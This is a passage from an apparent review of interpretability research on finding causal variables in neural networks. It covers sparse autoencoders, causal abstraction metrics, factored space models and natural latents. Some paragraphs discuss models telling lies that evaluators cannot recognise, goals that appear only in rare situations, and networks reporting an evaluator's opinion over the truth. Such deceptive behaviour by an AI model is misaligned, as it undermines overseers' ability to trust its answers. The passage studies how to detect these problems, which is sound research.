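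For language models, Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which use pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, again up to order and scale. It doesn't need labels for which concepts changed in each pair, but it can't separate concepts that always change together.

To recover "honesty" this way, researchers would need pairs in which honesty changes independently of confidence, helpfulness and everything else they want to distinguish it from. They can instruct a model to lie, but the instruction may also make it play a different character. Collecting pairs would be even harder for the lies they most want to detect, those that no human evaluator recognises.

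Ordinary sparse autoencoders, which researchers routinely train on large language models, have no such guarantee. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their 131,000 features.

### Factors that neurons have in common

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, look for a high-level model without proposing one first. They assume that low-level variables affect each other only through a smaller number of hidden factors. Some neurons feed into a factor, and others depend on it.

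Suppose three early neurons affect three later ones as follows:

| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | yes | yes | no |
| e₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| e₃ | no | yes | yes |

Two factors explain this pattern. Factor A receives input from e₁ and e₂ and affects l₁ and l₂, while factor B receives input from e₂ and e₃ and affects l₂ and l₃. The assumption that a few factors can reproduce the whole table of arrows is called low Boolean rank.

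In general, several sets of factors could reproduce the same table. Saulus and colleagues prove that the set is unique, apart from the order of the factors, if every factor has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds into only that factor and at least one that depends on only that factor. Here e₁ and l₁ are anchors for A, and e₃ and l₃ are anchors for B. We can find e₁ without knowing the factors, because no other row's arrows are a proper subset of the arrows in its row. Its row then shows which later neurons A affects. Neuron e₂ can belong to both factors, which a constructive abstraction wouldn't allow because its groups of neurons can't overlap.

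This determines which neurons belong to each factor, but not the scale on which to measure that factor. If A is a weighted sum of its input neurons, the theory determines A except for its unit and zero point. Without linearity, any invertible relabelling of a factor's values works equally well.

Saulus and colleagues also prove that the factor-only model is a uniform transformation of the neuron-only model. Beckers and Halpern criticised that notion because a modeller can choose a convenient translation of interventions. Here the translation follows from the functions that connect neurons and factors. But fixing a single neuron's value changes how a factor responds to the factors before it, rather than setting the factor. A developer who wants to set "honesty" still needs to find a combination of edits that does so.

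In simulations with 16 to 128 low-level variables and 3 to 8 factors, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least one of the two steps, from variables to factors or from factors to variables, was linear. When both steps were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. A perfect correlation isn't expected in that case, because the theory allows the recovered factors to be distorted.

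Five small networks were then trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. A person might check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. The method extracted three factors from the networks' 96 hidden neurons. One had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that allows for non-linear relationships, the best match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for unrelated primes such as 7.

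This is encouraging for divisibility by 2 but hard to interpret for divisibility by 3. The method may have missed the variable, or the networks may have used a shortcut that works for the numbers in the test. Someone also had to think of divisibility by 3 to make the comparison, so the method still needs human concepts, only at a later stage. The researchers also had to choose the number of factors, which the theory assumes is correct.

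A fully connected network doesn't fit the assumption exactly. Every neuron in one layer has an arrow to every neuron in the next, so a single factor could reproduce the table of arrows. To find more factors, the method has to treat weak connections as absent, and the factors it finds may depend on the cutoff for "weak". Saulus and colleagues haven't yet applied the method to a large network or tested whether setting the factors steers one reliably. If they do apply it to one, some factors could correspond to nothing that people have a word for. We might learn about the network from such factors, but we couldn't use them to answer a question about honesty unless we could express honesty in terms of them.

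### Concepts spread over a block

Even a successful method may recover only a "block", a group of coordinates that together represent a concept. Two separately trained models could then describe the same block in different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* examines whether an intervention on a block keeps its meaning when the coordinate system changes.

It proves that a new description preserves the meaning if it changes coordinates only within each block, or also moves them to new positions, provided we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. These are the only re-descriptions that preserve every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks.

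An example with two concepts, each carried by one yes-or-no coordinate, shows what goes wrong. Write them as x₁ and x₂. Suppose a second model records whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and also records x₂:

y₁ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0
y₂ = x₂

The second model loses no information. But the first concept now depends on both coordinates, so to set it to 0 we have to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁, and can't just set y₁ to a fixed value. Two descriptions can therefore contain the same information without supporting the same simple interventions.

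The paper illustrates its theorem on synthetic data using small autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. One network served as the reference, and ten others were candidates to receive edits from it. Four of the ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to keep. The researchers chose an edit to one concept in the reference, translated it into each of the four, and compared the results with what the edit should have produced. The error was at most 0.012 on a scale where 0 is perfect.

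Each block held more information than the concept, so many different edits to a block gave the concept the right value. The researchers chose the edit that changed the block least. A developer editing "honesty" would also need a rule for choosing among edits, and the high-level model doesn't include one.

The theorem assumes that we already have the blocks, the concepts and an exact abstraction connecting them. The experiment matched concepts to blocks using data labelled with the true concepts. So this work can't discover variables, but it shows which differences between two discovered sets of variables are harmless. It doesn't matter if two training runs find the same blocks with different internal coordinates, but if one run mixes blocks that the other separates, an edit may change more than one concept. The work hasn't been applied to a large neural network.

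### Checking what a search returns

Any search for variables needs a way to recognise a good result. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas, an electronic circuit, an old computer processor and a small transformer with weights compiled from a known program. The researchers also wrote incorrect descriptions of each system to test whether the measures would reject them.

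Measures that compare only predictions or correlations couldn't reliably do so. In six further experiments with subtly wrong descriptions, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the errors. It checks only the output, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called causal abstraction error. To compute it, they set some high-level variables to chosen values and randomly pick a low-level state that corresponds to those values. They then run both models and compare their high-level variables. They also perturb the low-level variables that the high-level description leaves out, to check that these variables don't matter.

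The three-neuron network that computes a maximum shows why this last check helps. With inputs 7 and 1, its hidden values h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 6, 0 and 8, and its output is 7. A description that ignores h₃ may still predict 7, but changing h₃ from 8 to 10 raises the output to 8, which shows that the description left out a variable that affects the output.

Causal abstraction error detected all six errors, but missed two without the check on omitted variables. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell the correct description from an incorrect one.

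Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one test, a transformer ranked the numbers in a list by size, and the wrong description failed only when the first number was the smallest. With lists of ten numbers, this happens a tenth of the time, and detecting the error reliably took about 25 interventions. The number of interventions needed is inversely proportional to how often the description fails. If a description of a language model were wrong on one prompt in a million, researchers would need millions of random interventions to find the error, unless they could guess which prompts to try.

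Méloux and colleagues suggest using their measure to guide a search for new descriptions. But they acknowledge that a complicated enough abstraction map might still pass, so a search that rewards low error could find one. The compiled transformer is also a much easier case than a large trained model, because its programmers knew the right variables before it existed.

### Variables as functions of independent factors

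Causal graphs work poorly when some variables are summaries of others. In the simplified cholesterol model, for example, total cholesterol is defined as LDL plus HDL, and a graph containing all three generally can't represent their independence relations exactly. *Factored Space Models* (2024), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, proposes a framework without this problem. Its possible states are all the combinations of values of some independent factors. A variable is any function of the state, so the framework treats detailed and high-level variables the same way.

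The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires a more complicated definition of history. It generalises the corresponding theorem about d-separation in causal graphs.

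Suppose somebody sends a bit, which is 1 in 30 per cent of cases, over a noisy line that flips it 10 per cent of the time. The factors are the sent bit and the flip. The received bit depends on both, so its history contains both factors, while the history of the sent bit contains only itself. The sent bit therefore comes before the received one.

Suppose we have data on both bits but don't know which was sent and which was received. The two are correlated, and an ordinary causal graph could have the arrow either way. But we can define a new variable for whether the bits match. A mismatch occurs 10 per cent of the time whatever the sent bit is, but about 21 per cent of the time when the received bit is 1 and 5 per cent when it is 0. So only the sent bit is independent of the match variable. Unless that independence is a coincidence, the sent bit and the match variable share no factors.

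We can calculate the sent bit from the received bit and whether the two match, so every factor in the sent bit's history must also be in the history of the received bit or of the match. None is in the history of the match, so all of them are in the history of the received bit, and the sent bit therefore comes first.

Here we found the direction by constructing a variable that wasn't on the original list, which is what alignment researchers would like to do. This method would fail if the sent bit were 1 half the time, because the received bit would then also be independent of the match and we couldn't tell which bit came first. The number of ways to build the states from two or more factors also grows quickly, from three for the four states of two bits to 1,680 for eight states.

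Garrabrant and co-authors develop the mathematics but don't test it on a large neural network. In such a network, the activations are functions of the input, so the factors would have to be independent components of the input text. Nobody knows what those components are. Even if we knew them, most activations in later layers would probably depend on almost all of them. The activations' histories would then overlap, and we would learn little from the framework about how the activations are related. The framework allows a variable for "honesty", since any function of the state is a variable, but we would have to know which function to use.

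### Concepts that different minds can share

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when two agents with different internal models must have a concept in common. They suppose that both agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them using different hidden variables, or latents. This makes their work relevant to eliciting latent knowledge, where Friedl and colleagues had to assume that the AI system and the true model use the same variables.

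In the simplest case, the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose we photograph the same playing card twice, with the lighting chosen at random each time. The card's identity is a natural latent because it explains everything the photographs have in common and we can read it from either one. The lighting in the first photograph is not a natural latent, because the second photograph contains no information about it.

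The main theorem is that if one agent's latent satisfies mediation and another agent's satisfies redundancy, the second latent is a function of the first. To see why, suppose the first agent's latent had the same value for a king and a queen. Given that value, the photographs are independent, so a king in one could appear with a queen in the other. But both photographs always show the same card. The first agent's latent must therefore distinguish the king from the queen, whatever else it contains.

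The result also holds approximately, so small violations of the conditions introduce only small errors in translation. Let Λ be the first latent and Λ′ the second. If the two parts still share ε₁ bits of information given Λ, and either part alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

For an AI system, this would mean that if a human concept is redundant across two sets of observations, any of the system's latents that explains what those sets have in common must contain the concept. The theorem doesn't require a list of the system's variables. It shows that a translation exists but not how to find it inside a network, and the translation could be a very complicated function.

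Many systems have no natural latent at all. Two bits that are each 1 half the time and agree 90 per cent of the time are an example. If we use the first bit as the latent, it explains the correlation perfectly, but knowing the second bit still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. If we use a constant as the latent, we can work it out from either bit, but it leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Neither choice comes close to satisfying both conditions.

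The analyst also has to decide how to divide the observations. If the parts are two separate conversations, each might reveal the model's general manner and any goal it pursues everywhere. Safety researchers often most want to find goals that affect behaviour only in rare situations, but such a goal fails the redundancy condition if one of the conversations shows no sign of it.

Wentworth and Lorell prove these results but do not test them on a large neural network. Even if the conditions held in one, the problem of getting honest answers could remain unsolved. Suppose an evaluator is right about every question in the data. The true answer and the evaluator's opinion always have the same value, so they count as the same latent. The theorem could guarantee that the network has this latent, but we still wouldn't know whether the network will report the truth or the evaluator's opinion when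 the two differ.
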